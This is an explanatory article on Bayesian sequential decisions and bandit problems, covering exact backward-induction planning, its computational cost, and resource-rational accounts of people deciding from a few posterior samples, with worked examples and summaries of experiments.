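# Acting on a few posterior samples: resource-rational approximations to Bayesian sequential decisions

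## What is a Bayesian sequential decision, and why is the exact answer expensive?

A Bayesian sequential decision is a series of choices in which an agent does not know how well its options work, assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and updates them after every outcome. A doctor who allocates patients one by one between two treatments faces such a problem, as does a traveller who must repeatedly choose an airline on an unfamiliar route. The exact rule from Bayesian decision theory is to take, at each step, the action with the highest expected total reward, including the later reward gained by learning from its outcome. Applying this rule requires a calculation that covers every future the agent might meet. The size of that calculation motivates a proposal from cognitive science that people act on one or a few samples from their beliefs instead of using the full set of probabilities.

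### Beliefs as counts

The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, an updated distribution that accounts for the evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next observation.

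When every outcome is either a success or a failure, we can update beliefs by adding one to a count. We describe beliefs about an option's unknown success rate θ with a Beta distribution, Beta(s, f), whose density is proportional to θ^(s−1) (1−θ)^(f−1). A success has probability θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which raises s by one. A failure multiplies it by 1−θ, which raises f by one. This is called Beta-Bernoulli updating (a Bernoulli variable is one with two outcomes).

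Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The mean of Beta(s, f) is s/(s+f), which is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds. Starting from the uniform prior, three successes and one failure give Beta(4, 2) and a predicted success rate of two thirds. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, interprets the starting counts as pseudo-observations, successes and failures that the agent acts as if it had seen before the first trial. The total s+f determines how firm the belief is. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.08. An agent that kept only the mean would lose this difference, which matters for planning.

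### The bandit problem

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only by choosing it. The finite version has K options and T choices, and the aim is to collect as many successes as possible. Jacko traces the problem to the biostatistician William Thompson in 1933 and, apparently independently, to the mathematician Herbert Robbins in 1952. It already had a reputation for difficulty during the war. Peter Whittle, a mathematician who later worked on it, recalled a suggestion that the Allies drop the problem over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Richard Bellman put it into the framework of dynamic programming in 1956.

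The difficulty is that the agent must choose between exploiting what it knows, by taking the option that looks best so far, and exploring, by trying an option it knows little about. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) simulated 10,000 trials of 148 patients each, with a standard treatment that worked 30% of the time and a new one that worked 50% of the time. Allocating patients evenly at random produced 59 successes per trial on average. Giving each patient whichever treatment had the higher posterior mean raised this to 68, but in 17% of the trials that rule gave up on the better treatment, usually after an unlucky start from which it could not recover. Two rules that also valued the information a treatment might provide reached 70 and 71 successes, and gave up on the better treatment in 0.4% and 3% of trials, respectively.

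### Planning backward from the last choice

An exact planner is an agent that uses the whole posterior and works out the value of every future course of play. It can do so with a recursion named after Bellman. Let x stand for the agent's current counts on all options, h for the number of choices left, and μ_k for the posterior mean of option k. Then

$$Q_h(k; x) = \mu_k\,\big[1 + V_{h-1}(x \text{ with a success added to } k)\big] + (1-\mu_k)\,V_{h-1}(x \text{ with a failure added to } k)$$

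$$V_h(x) = \max_k Q_h(k; x), \qquad V_0(x) = 0$$

Here Q is the value of choosing a particular option now and playing as well as possible afterwards, and V is the value of the best option. An option's value is its chance of paying off now plus the value of best play from each of the two belief states that could follow, weighted by that state's probability. Because V is defined in terms of V with one fewer choice left, the agent solves the last choice first and works back to the present, a procedure called backward induction.

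Bellman studied a problem with one option of known quality and one of unknown quality. In a small example, option A succeeds at a known rate of 0.6, while option B's success rate has a uniform prior, and hence a mean of 0.5. The agent learns nothing from choosing A, so if A is the best choice now, it will still be the best choice with fewer choices left, and settling on A is worth 0.6 for every remaining choice.

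Take three choices left, and suppose the agent starts with B.

- If B succeeds (probability 1/2), beliefs about it become Beta(2, 1), with mean 2/3 and two choices left. Choosing B again is now best. A second success moves its mean to 3/4, and the agent stays with B for the last choice; a failure moves the mean to 1/2, and the agent goes back to A. The value is 2/3 × (1 + 0.75) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367.
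- If B fails, beliefs become Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3. The agent does best to take A twice, for a value of 1.2.

Starting with B is therefore worth 1/2 × (1 + 1.367) + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783. Starting with A is worth slightly more, 3 × 0.6 = 1.800.

With four choices left, the exact planner starts with B, even though B looks worse than A. After a success on B, the three remaining choices are worth 2.067, and after a failure they are worth 1.8, by choosing A each time. Starting with B is therefore worth 1/2 × (1 + 2.067) + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433, compared with 2.400 for starting with A.

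| Choices left | Start with A | Start with B | Value of information from trying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.133 |

The last column shows the value of information, which is the value a choice has because its outcome improves later choices. Trying B always lowers immediate expected reward by 0.1. The benefit comes entirely from the chance that B turns out well and the agent can switch to it, and it grows with the number of choices left.

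The effect becomes large over longer horizons. Villar and colleagues tabulate the success rate at which an agent would be indifferent between an option with that known rate and an uncertain one. For an uncertain option with a uniform prior, this rate is 0.50 with one choice left, 0.81 with 40 left, and 0.86 with 80 left. A planner with 40 choices left should therefore try an option it knows nothing about over one known to succeed 80% of the time.

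The same tables show why the posterior mean is not enough to choose between options. Suppose one option has one success and two failures, and another has five successes and five failures, each on top of a uniform prior. Their posterior means are 0.4 and 0.5. With 80 choices left, the first option has the higher break-even rate (0.655 against 0.638) because less is known about it. With 40 left, the second option's rate is slightly higher, and at the last choice only the means matter.

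Exact planning is optimal given the prior, which means it does best on average over the success rates that the prior allows. A simpler rule can still beat it at particular rates. Jacko found that when the true rates were 0.1 and 0.3, a rule that treats the present choice as the last chance to learn collected more successes than the full recursion.

### How the calculation grows

The recursion needs a value for every state of belief the agent could reach. For three options and ten choices, the count comes from Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, who ran an experiment in which people repeatedly chose among three fictitious airlines and learned after each flight whether it was on time. A state consists of six numbers, the successes and failures on each airline. Before the first flight there is one possible state,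 before the second there are six, and before the tenth there are 2,002. The total over all ten flights is 5,005. Each state requires a value for each of the three airlines, which makes 15,015 action values. For K options and T choices the general formulas are

$$\text{states} = \binom{T+2K-1}{2K}, \qquad \text{action values} = K\binom{T+2K-1}{2K}$$

Counting successes and failures saves a lot of work. Each flight has six possible results (three airlines, two outcomes), so about ten million histories can precede the tenth flight. But the order of events does not affect the posterior, so all histories with the same counts can share one table entry. The counts are called a sufficient statistic. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how, in sequential experiments generally, a table of polynomial size can replace a decision tree of exponential size when the payoff depends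 on the data only through such a summary.

The number of belief states grows polynomially with the number of choices, but this growth can still be steep. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number as of order T^(2K) for T choices and K options, so each further option adds two to the exponent. Doubling the number of flights in the airline problem to twenty raises the number of belief states from 5,005 to 177,100. With 40 choices, four options give 314 million states, which take about 2.5 gigabytes to store at one number per state, and five options give 8.2 billion. An older survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), describes the computation as exponential in the number of choices, which is true of the tree of histories but overstates the growth of the table when the number of options is fixed.

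Whether the exact solution is intractable depends on who computes it. Jacko lists its intractability first among the myths about the two-option problem. In 1964 a UNIVAC computer handled a horizon of 25 choices, and most later publications stopped at one or two hundred. With efficient code on an ordinary 2019 computer, Jacko solved about 1,000 choices in minutes and up to 4,440 in days. The airline problem is trivial for such a computer, but not for a person who has a few seconds per choice and no table to consult. With more than a handful of options, the exact computation becomes impractical for a computer too.

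One well-known shortcut applies when the choices go on forever and later rewards count for progressively less. The problem then splits into separate calculations, one for each option. Each calculation gives a score, called the Gittins index, and the best policy always takes the option with the highest score. *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that computing this score for an option with a Beta prior is nontrivial, because the counts can grow without limit, and that practical methods approximate or bound it. The shortcut does not carry over to a fixed number of choices, because the value of an option's record then depends on how many choices remain.

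### When the prior is itself uncertain

So far we have taken the prior as given. In many settings, an agent faces related problems and can learn from earlier ones what to expect in the next. For example, a traveller who has flown several routes with the same airlines does not start a new route with a uniform prior. Khosravi and colleagues model this by drawing each airline's success rate on a route from a Beta distribution specific to that airline and constant across routes. The traveller does not know these distributions and considers a set of candidates for them.

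The posterior over the candidate priors is the hyper-posterior. It is updated like any other posterior. After each route, each candidate's weight is multiplied by the probability of that route's results under that candidate, and the weights are rescaled. In their two-airline example, one candidate gives the airline Ascend a Beta(3, 1) prior and its rival Summit a Beta(2, 1) prior, and the other candidate reverses the two. Both start with a weight of one half. Suppose the traveller takes three flights on a route, all with Ascend and all on time. This result has a probability of 0.5 under the first candidate and 0.4 under the second, so the weight on the first rises only to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Evidence about priors accumulates slowly because each route's results are only indirectly informative about the distribution its on-time rates were drawn from.

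The hyper-posterior adds to the exact planner's computation. The planner must average over all the candidate priors at every state in the table and repeat the whole backward induction for each new route, because the weights have changed since the last one.

### Choice noise

The recursion picks a best option at every state, but people do not choose so consistently. To compare the recursion with human choices, researchers have to allow for some randomness, because otherwise a single suboptimal choice would rule the model out. They usually add one of two forms of choice noise, which is randomness that enters after the agent has valued its options.

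Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the best option with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all K options, the best one included:

$$P(k) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{k \text{ is best}\}}{\text{number of options tied for best}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Under the softmax rule, the probability of an option rises smoothly with its value, and a temperature τ sets how sharply:

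$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(Q(k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(Q(j)/\tau)}$$

As τ approaches zero the agent always takes the best option, and as τ grows its choices become uniform.

The two rules disagree about which mistakes are likely. With four choices left in the example above, B beats A by only 0.033. If B then fails, A beats B by 0.267 on the next choice. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 makes the better choice 95% of the time in both situations. A softmax agent with τ = 0.1 makes it 58% of the time in the first and 94% in the second, because softmax noise depends on how much is at stake. (These figures treat all later choices as free of noise. Khosravi and colleagues have the planner anticipate its own future errors, which lowers the value of every continuation.)

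In a model that plans ahead, Q already includes the value of information, so an exact planner tries an uncertain option when that option has the highest Q. Both kinds of noise therefore represent only departures from the choices Q favors, not deliberate exploration.

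## When does a suboptimal choice count as an efficient use of limited computation?

The exact planner maximizes expected reward without accounting for the computation this takes. People need time and mental effort to make decisions, and they could use both for something else, so the strategy that earns the most reward may not be the best one to use. Cognitive scientists call a strategy resource-rational if, among the strategies an agent can carry out, it best balances expected reward against the computation required. Under this definition, a choice can be suboptimal by the exact planner's standard and still come from the best available strategy.

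### The definition

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the resource-rational strategy h* as

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h]\Big)$$

The set H contains only strategies that the agent's brain can execute. A strategy's cost is an opportunity cost, which depends on how long the strategy runs, which mental resources it uses, and how much reward those resources could have produced elsewhere. Reward and cost must therefore be measured in the same unit.

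In the earlier example, option A succeeds at a known rate of 0.6, and option B's success rate has a uniform prior. The table compares three strategies when five choices remain. The penalties for computation are invented for illustration and measured in successes.

| Strategy | Expected successes | Assumed cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the option with the higher posterior mean (here, A every time) | 3.000 | 0 | 3.000 |
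| Take B until it fails, then A for good | 3.080 | 0.010 | 3.070 |
| Exact planning | 3.087 | 0.050 | 3.037 |

With these penalties for computation, taking B until it fails is the resource-rational strategy, even though it sometimes makes suboptimal choices. If B succeeds twice and then fails, the strategy moves to A, while the exact planner tries B once more because B's posterior mean is still 0.6 and another trial would be informative. An agent that planned exactly to avoid such errors would lose more to the computation penalty than it gained in reward. If the agent could not carry out the resource-rational strategy, exact planning would have the higher net value of the remaining two. Whether a suboptimal choice counts as efficient therefore depends on the available strategies and their computation penalties as well as on the choice itself.

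Working out h* before every decision would be harder than making the decision itself, and an agent would need still more thought to decide how much effort to put into working it out. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, describe this infinite regress as a flaw of early models of deliberation. Lieder and Griffiths avoid it by assuming that evolution, development and learning have already mostly solved the problem and left people with simple rules. Since these processes draw on limited experience, they also give a weaker definition, under which the best strategy is the one with the highest average net reward across the environments consistent with that experience.

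### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that a rational strategy has to suit the limits of the mind as well as the world outside it. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 might take the second because all its payoffs are above $5, without looking at the other five.

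The statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as maximizing expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Artificial intelligence researchers, including Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian in 1995, developed a related idea into the theory of bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that this theory concerns the best algorithm for selecting an action, whereas classical decision theory concerns the best action. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, turned bounded optimality into a method for modeling human thought, which Lieder and Griffiths later applied to memory, attention, perception, language and decisions.

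Resource-rationality is a standard for comparing strategies, and satisficing, the strategy of stopping at the first good-enough option, sometimes meets it. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is optimal in certain problems where gathering information uses resources, provided the agent adapts its threshold for what is good enough.

Resource-rationality also differs from a fixed set of heuristics. Psychologists have described so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. A resource-rational analysis instead derives the heuristic from the problem and from how much time and effort deciding takes. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for efficient ways to choose among bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until the player clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more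 likely than the rest, the search produced a heuristic that was new to the literature, in which the player checks only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this heuristic on such problems.

### The steps of an analysis

A resource-rational analysis has five steps in Lieder and Griffiths' version.

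1. Describe the problem that the mind has to solve and its ideal solution, leaving computational limits aside. For a bandit problem, the ideal solution is the exact planner's recursion.
2. Posit a set of operations that the mind can perform, and a cost for each. One such operation is to draw a single sample from the posterior.
3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade-off between reward and cost using those operations.
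4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the description of the problem or the assumed operations and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

If sampling is the only operation, the derivation comes down to choosing D, and for a wide range of costs the best D is close to one. With more kinds of operation, the derivation becomes a sequential decision problem of its own. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) formulates this problem with the agent's beliefs as states and computations as actions. Each computation has a cost and may change the beliefs. The agent can stop at any point and collect the expected reward of the plan that then looks best. This problem also quickly becomes too large to solve exactly, so researchers mostly approximate its solution by reinforcement learning, which uses trial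 and error in simulation.

Revising a model often means analyzing an operation that the first version took for granted, such as drawing an exact sample from a posterior, which can be very hard even once. Griffiths and colleagues describe an analysis that replaces this operation with the steps of a standard sampling algorithm, which starts from a guess, proposes small adjustments, and accepts or rejects each one. When time is valuable, an efficient agent stops adjusting early, so its estimates remain too close to the initial guess. People make the same error, which psychologists call anchoring.

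### Cost as distance from a default

Another version of the theory does not list operations at all. It puts a price on how far an agent's choices depart from a default policy, meaning what the agent would do without deliberating. In the formulation of Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, the agent chooses its probabilities π(a) to maximize

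$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where U(a) is the value of option a and π₀ is the default policy. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero for an agent that follows its default and grows as the agent becomes more selective. The parameter β converts units of information into units of reward.

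To find the maximum, we differentiate with respect to each π(a), subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, U(a) − (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) has the same value for every option, so

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{b}\pi_0(b)\,\exp(\beta\,U(b))}$$

With a uniform default, this is the softmax rule with temperature τ = 1/β. Softmax is therefore the best policy for an agent that must use more computation to choose more precisely, whereas the previous section introduced it as noise that researchers add to a model to account for human inconsistency.

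The earlier example shows how errors can be worth making. When A beat B by 0.267, a softmax agent with τ = 0.1 chose A 94% of the time. Choosing A every time would add 0.017 to its expected reward but raise its information cost by 0.024, from 0.045 to 0.069.

For a series of choices, Ortega and Braun replace the maximum in the Bellman recursion with a softer function:

$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_k \pi_0(k)\,\exp(\beta\,Q(k))$$

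This approaches the ordinary maximum as β grows. For finite β it is lower, because it accounts for the agent's later errors and the penalty for the information the agent will use.

Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, derive the default from the agent's own behavior. They penalize the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how closely the agent tailors its action to its situation. The optimal policy is again a softmax, but biased toward actions the agent often takes in other situations. A traveller who usually flies with one airline would tend to choose it even on a route where a rival is slightly better, and more so as the penalty increased. Bhui and colleagues use this bias to explain why people repeat past choices.

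Sweeney and colleagues show that the average divergence from a fixed default equals the mutual information plus a term for the mismatch between the default and the agent's average behavior. The two measures are therefore equal when the default matches that average behavior. The same review shows that, under standard convexity conditions, a fixed limit on divergence and a penalty per unit of divergence lead to the same policy. Choices in a single problem therefore cannot distinguish an agent with a fixed limit from one with a penalty, but a change in stakes can. If every reward doubles, the agent with the fixed limit keeps the same policy, while the agent with the penalty becomes more accurate.

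The information-theoretic version is incomplete for sequential decisions because its formula takes the values of the options as given, whereas in a bandit problem most of the computation goes into finding those values. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, suggest information cost as a baseline when no particular process imposes constraints. They list the number of samples an algorithm draws as one of the more concrete resources a model can count.

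### Temperature as a number of samples

A theorem by Ortega and Braun links information cost to sampling. Suppose an agent draws α options at random, with repeats allowed, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. Let M_α(a) be the probability that it ends up with option a, and let π_α(a) be the probability that a softmax agent with inverse temperature α chooses a. Then

$$\big|\pi_\alpha(a) - M_\alpha(a)\big| \le e^{-(\alpha-\xi)\,\delta}$$

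where ξ and δ are positive constants that do not depend on α. As α grows, the difference between the two agents shrinks exponentially, so Ortega and Braun interpret the inverse temperature as the number of samples an agent draws before choosing. On this interpretation, a person with noisy choices is one who stopped searching early.

The correspondence is loose for the small numbers that matter for few-sample agents. When α is below ξ, the bound is greater than one and so uninformative. In the example above, with an inverse temperature of 10, softmax finds the better of two options 94% of the time. An agent that makes ten random draws from the two options and keeps the better one fails once in 1,024 attempts on average, and it needs only four draws to reach 94%.

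The theorem also concerns samples of options, whereas a few-sample agent samples hypotheses about how good the options are, so the randomness in its choices depends on how uncertain it is. Suppose A is known to succeed at a rate of 0.6, and the agent's beliefs about B's success rate have a mean of 0.5. An agent that draws one success rate for B from its beliefs, and chooses B if the draw exceeds 0.6, will choose B 35% of the time if its beliefs are Beta(2, 2) but only about 10% if they are Beta(20, 20). A softmax over the posterior means gives the same probability in both cases. More computation makes choices less random in both versions of the theory, but a temperature fitted to someone's choices is not an estimate of D.

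### Three separate claims

The proposal that people act efficiently on a few samples combines three claims, which need different evidence.

- People's choices are suboptimal: they earn less than an exact planner would.
- Their choices fit a cheap algorithm, such as acting on D posterior samples.
- That algorithm is efficient: no other strategy they could carry out offers a better balance of reward and cost.

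To show that a choice is suboptimal, researchers need to know what the person believes and wants. An apparent mistake may be the right choice for someone whose prior or goals differ from those the experimenter assumed. Lieder and Griffiths list several well-known biases that other researchers have explained this way.

An algorithm that uses little computation can fit people's choices well and still be inefficient. Griffiths and colleagues use the term "rational process model" for a model that borrows an approximation method from statistics or computer science. Such a model is rational in a weak sense, because it derives from the ideal solution and would approach it with enough computation. But it may still use its limited computation poorly.

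In some perception experiments, people appear to use a good algorithm inefficiently. In a typical task, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Researchers commonly model these judgments as a process that accumulates evidence until the total reaches a threshold. For any required speed, this process achieves the highest possible accuracy, and one threshold maximizes reward per unit of time. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather more evidence than that threshold requires.

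Efficiency can also be a matter of degree. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although their planning matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Strategies that differ in many steps can therefore have similar net value. When they do, Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution and learning may not produce the best one.

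A claim of efficiency is also only as strong as the evidence about people's computational limits. Lieder and Griffiths require a strategy to be optimal under people's actual limits, but researchers often have to estimate those limits from behavior. Bates, Sims and Jacobs object, in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, that the approach does not restrict what counts as a constraint. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring processing speed or memory capacity independently. Where that is impossible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to capture, rather than by its fit to the original data.

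## Why can one or a few samples be enough for a single decision?

The idea that people decide from a few samples came from experiments in which answers averaged over many people agreed with Bayesian predictions, but individual answers often did not. Sampling would explain this. If each person draws one hypothesis from the posterior and answers as if it were true, the group's answers will be distributed in proportion to the posterior, and their average will look Bayesian even though nobody has used the whole distribution. Later work showed that an agent who answers this way loses less accuracy than one might expect, and can earn more reward per hour than an agent who deliberates longer.

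### Individual answers behind the group average

In an experiment by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), participants learned to sort nine objects into categories A and B and then classified seven new ones. The objects differed in four binary features, none of which separated the categories perfectly. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues (2008) modeled the task with a posterior over logical rules, such as "call it A if the first feature is 0". Their model gives more probability to simple rules and less to rules that misclassify the training objects. The average of all the rules' classifications, weighted by posterior probability, explained 98% of the variance in how often the group called each object an A.

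Much of the posterior probability falls on simple rules that use only the first feature or only the third. A person who sorts by the first feature will answer AAABBBB on the seven new objects, and a person who sorts by the third will answer BBAABAB. Both rules put object 0000 in category A, as did 82% of participants. The two rules classify 0110 differently, and 56% of participants put it in A. People using different rules can therefore produce graded group averages even if each person applies a rule strictly.

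The full patterns of answers can distinguish such a mixture from a group in which everyone averages over all the rules. If everyone averaged and always gave the more probable answer, they would all produce the same pattern, apart from slips. If they instead answered each question at random with the group's probabilities, each person's seven answers would be independent of one another. The best model with independent answers matches every group average by construction but explains only 24% of the variance in how often the different patterns occurred. Goodman and colleagues' model, in which each person draws one rule from the posterior and applies it throughout with occasional random errors, explains 85%.

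In another experiment, Goodman and colleagues showed 47 students a few examples of invented organisms with seven features, then asked them to classify all 128 possible organisms. One participant's answers agreed with a single-feature rule on 97% of the organisms, although a different single-feature rule fitted the examples better. An agent who samples a rule will sometimes answer this way, but one who always picks the most probable rule would not.

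### Two remembered cases or two draws

A second line of evidence concerns predictions about everyday quantities. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a movie will earn in total if it has earned $10 million so far, or how long a man who is now 18 will live. Each student made one prediction about each of five kinds of event. If t is the amount so far and T is the total, and if we are equally likely to encounter the event at any point in its course, Bayes' rule gives

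$$p(T \mid t) \;\propto\; \frac{p(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \ge t$$

The best guess in the study's analysis is the median of this distribution, which depends heavily on the prior. Life spans follow a roughly normal distribution, so the best guess for anyone young or middle-aged is about 75 years. Movie earnings follow a power law, with many small totals and a few enormous ones, so the best guess is always about one and a half times the earnings so far. The students' median predictions followed these best guesses for life spans and movie earnings, and did the same for movie running times, poem lengths and terms in Congress. They overestimated the reigns of pharaohs, apparently because they thought a typical reign was longer than it was.

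Each student answered only once per kind of event, so these medians describe a crowd. In a reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) proposed that each person knows very little. In their model, a person recalls two instances, say two poems, discards any shorter than the amount already observed, and reports the smallest that remains. If none remain, the person guesses 30% more than the observed amount. Simulated crowds reproduced most of the students' medians. The model did badly for a man aged 96, because the simulated people usually recalled no one older and guessed that he would live to about 125. Using a smaller guessing factor for life spans fixed this.

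Mozer and colleagues argued that a model with 20 samples per person would have been much the same theory as the Bayesian one, but that with two samples the accounts "have to be viewed as qualitatively distinct". Their objection combines two different cases. One person might have only two instances in memory and so know little about the distribution. Another might know the whole distribution but draw from it only once or twice for each answer. If we ask the same question again, the first person still has the same two instances, while the second can draw new samples.

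Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the first possibility by asking people for many predictions in a chain. After each prediction, the experimenters picked a new observed amount at random between zero and the total the person had just predicted. Suppose someone remembers only two life spans, 70 and 89 years. Once this person answers 70, every later question concerns a man younger than 70, and the answer is always 70. If someone instead draws each answer afresh from the correct posterior, the answers keep changing, and in the long run they follow the prior, wherever the chain began. The results were inconsistent with the fixed-instance model, in which people rely on a small fixed memory, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals know a good deal about these distributions. The results are still compatible with people knowing the distribution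 and drawing only a few samples from it.

The spread of the original answers also fits sampling. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) compared the students' answers with the full posterior and found that they varied about as much as draws from it would, except for predictions of life spans, which varied less. The answers would not normally match the posterior this way if everyone had reported its median with a little random error. But the comparison pools one answer from each of many students, so part of the spread could reflect differences in what they believed.

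To look for variation within a person, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. If the two guesses have the same error variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

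so a second guess helps only to the extent that it brings new errors. Among people who gave the second guess three weeks later, averaging helped more. FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the study, by Steegen and colleagues in 2014, which found the effect at both delays.

If each guess were a fresh draw, a delay between guesses should make no difference. Vul and colleagues suggest that people reuse earlier samples while they still remember them. They cite a finding that people with lower working memory capacity give less correlated guesses. But reuse also makes sampling harder to detect. When Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the prices of products such as diamond rings several times, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while the differences between people tracked real prices more closely. This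 pattern could arise because people reuse a few draws or because they hold different, narrow beliefs. Other kinds of random error could also make repeated guesses vary, and separating them from sampling takes more specialized tests.

### How accurate is a majority vote?

Whatever the best account of these experiments, we can ask how much an agent loses by acting on a few samples. A few-sample agent draws hypotheses S₁, …, S_D from its posterior and chooses the action with the highest total utility across them:

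$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{D} U(a, S_i)$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, exactly one is right, and only being right matters. Each sample then favors one of the answers, and the rule becomes a majority vote. Let p be the posterior probability of the better answer, with p at least one half. For an odd number of samples, the probability that the vote goes to the better answer is

$$q_D = \sum_{m=(D+1)/2}^{D} \binom{D}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{D-m}$$

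The better answer is right with probability p, and the other with probability 1−p, so the agent's accuracy is

$$A_D = p\,q_D + (1-p)(1-q_D)$$

When p = 0.7, an agent who uses the full posterior always picks the better answer and is right 70% of the time. With one sample, the agent picks the better answer 70% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. With three samples, the majority favors the better answer with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and accuracy rises to 61.4%. With five, it is 63.5%. If the agent breaks ties at random, two samples give the same accuracy as one, and four the same as three, so an even number is never worth drawing here.

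The first sample raises accuracy eight percentage points above guessing, but the second and third together add only about three more. The agent needs to know only which answer is more probable, which takes far fewer samples than estimating p accurately. Vul and colleagues contrast this with Jacob Bernoulli's calculation that "moral certainty" about the probability of an event with two possible outcomes requires more than 25,000 observations.

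The loss also depends on p. If p is close to one half, the samples are uninformative, but even using the full posterior is little better than guessing. If p is close to one, the first sample almost always gives the right answer and later ones usually agree. Extra samples help most when p is around 0.7, so the example above is relatively unfavorable to an agent who draws only one.

An agent who does not know p in advance can average over its possible values. If all values are equally likely, the average has a simple form, which we can derive from the counting rule for Beta beliefs. The true state of the world is distributed, from the agent's point of view, like one more draw from the posterior. If m of D samples favor an answer, the probability that the next draw favors it too is (m+1)/(D+2). Every value of m from 0 to D is equally likely, so averaging over the size of the majority gives

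$$\bar{A}_D = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(D+2)} \qquad (D \text{ odd})$$

Guessing gives an average accuracy of 0.5, and using the full posterior gives 0.75. One sample gives 0.667, two thirds of the way from guessing to the full posterior. Three samples give 0.700, and five give 0.714.

### Reward per unit of time

So far drawing more samples has always been at least as good as drawing fewer. That changes when sampling takes time that the agent could spend on further decisions. Let r be the time needed to carry out an action, measured in samples, so that r = 10 means that acting takes as long as drawing ten samples. A decision then takes r + D units of time. If a correct choice earns 1 and an error costs c, the reward rate is

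$$R_D = \frac{A_D - c\,(1-A_D)}{r + D}$$

The table shows this calculation for p = 0.7 and r = 10. The last two columns give the expected reward over 1,000 units of time.

| Samples (D) | Probability of choosing the better answer | Accuracy | Reward if errors cost nothing | Reward if an error costs as much as a success earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | 52.7 | 14.5 |
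| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 47.2 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | 42.3 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.650 | 38.2 | 17.6 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.660 | 34.8 | 16.9 |

In this example, one sample is best if errors carry no penalty. An agent who draws five makes better decisions but completes fewer in the same time, and earns about 20% less. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a success, five samples are best, and an agent who draws one earns about 19% less. Going from one sample to five lengthens each decision by 36%. It raises the expected reward per decision by only 9% without the penalty (from 0.58 to 0.635), but by 68% with it (from 0.16 to 0.27). One sample remains best until the penalty reaches about two thirds of the reward for a success.

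With the same numbers and no penalty, an agent that computes the exact posterior earns more than the one-sample agent only if the computation takes less time than drawing about 3.3 samples. With the penalty, it earns more than the five-sample agent only if the computation takes less time than drawing about 12 samples.

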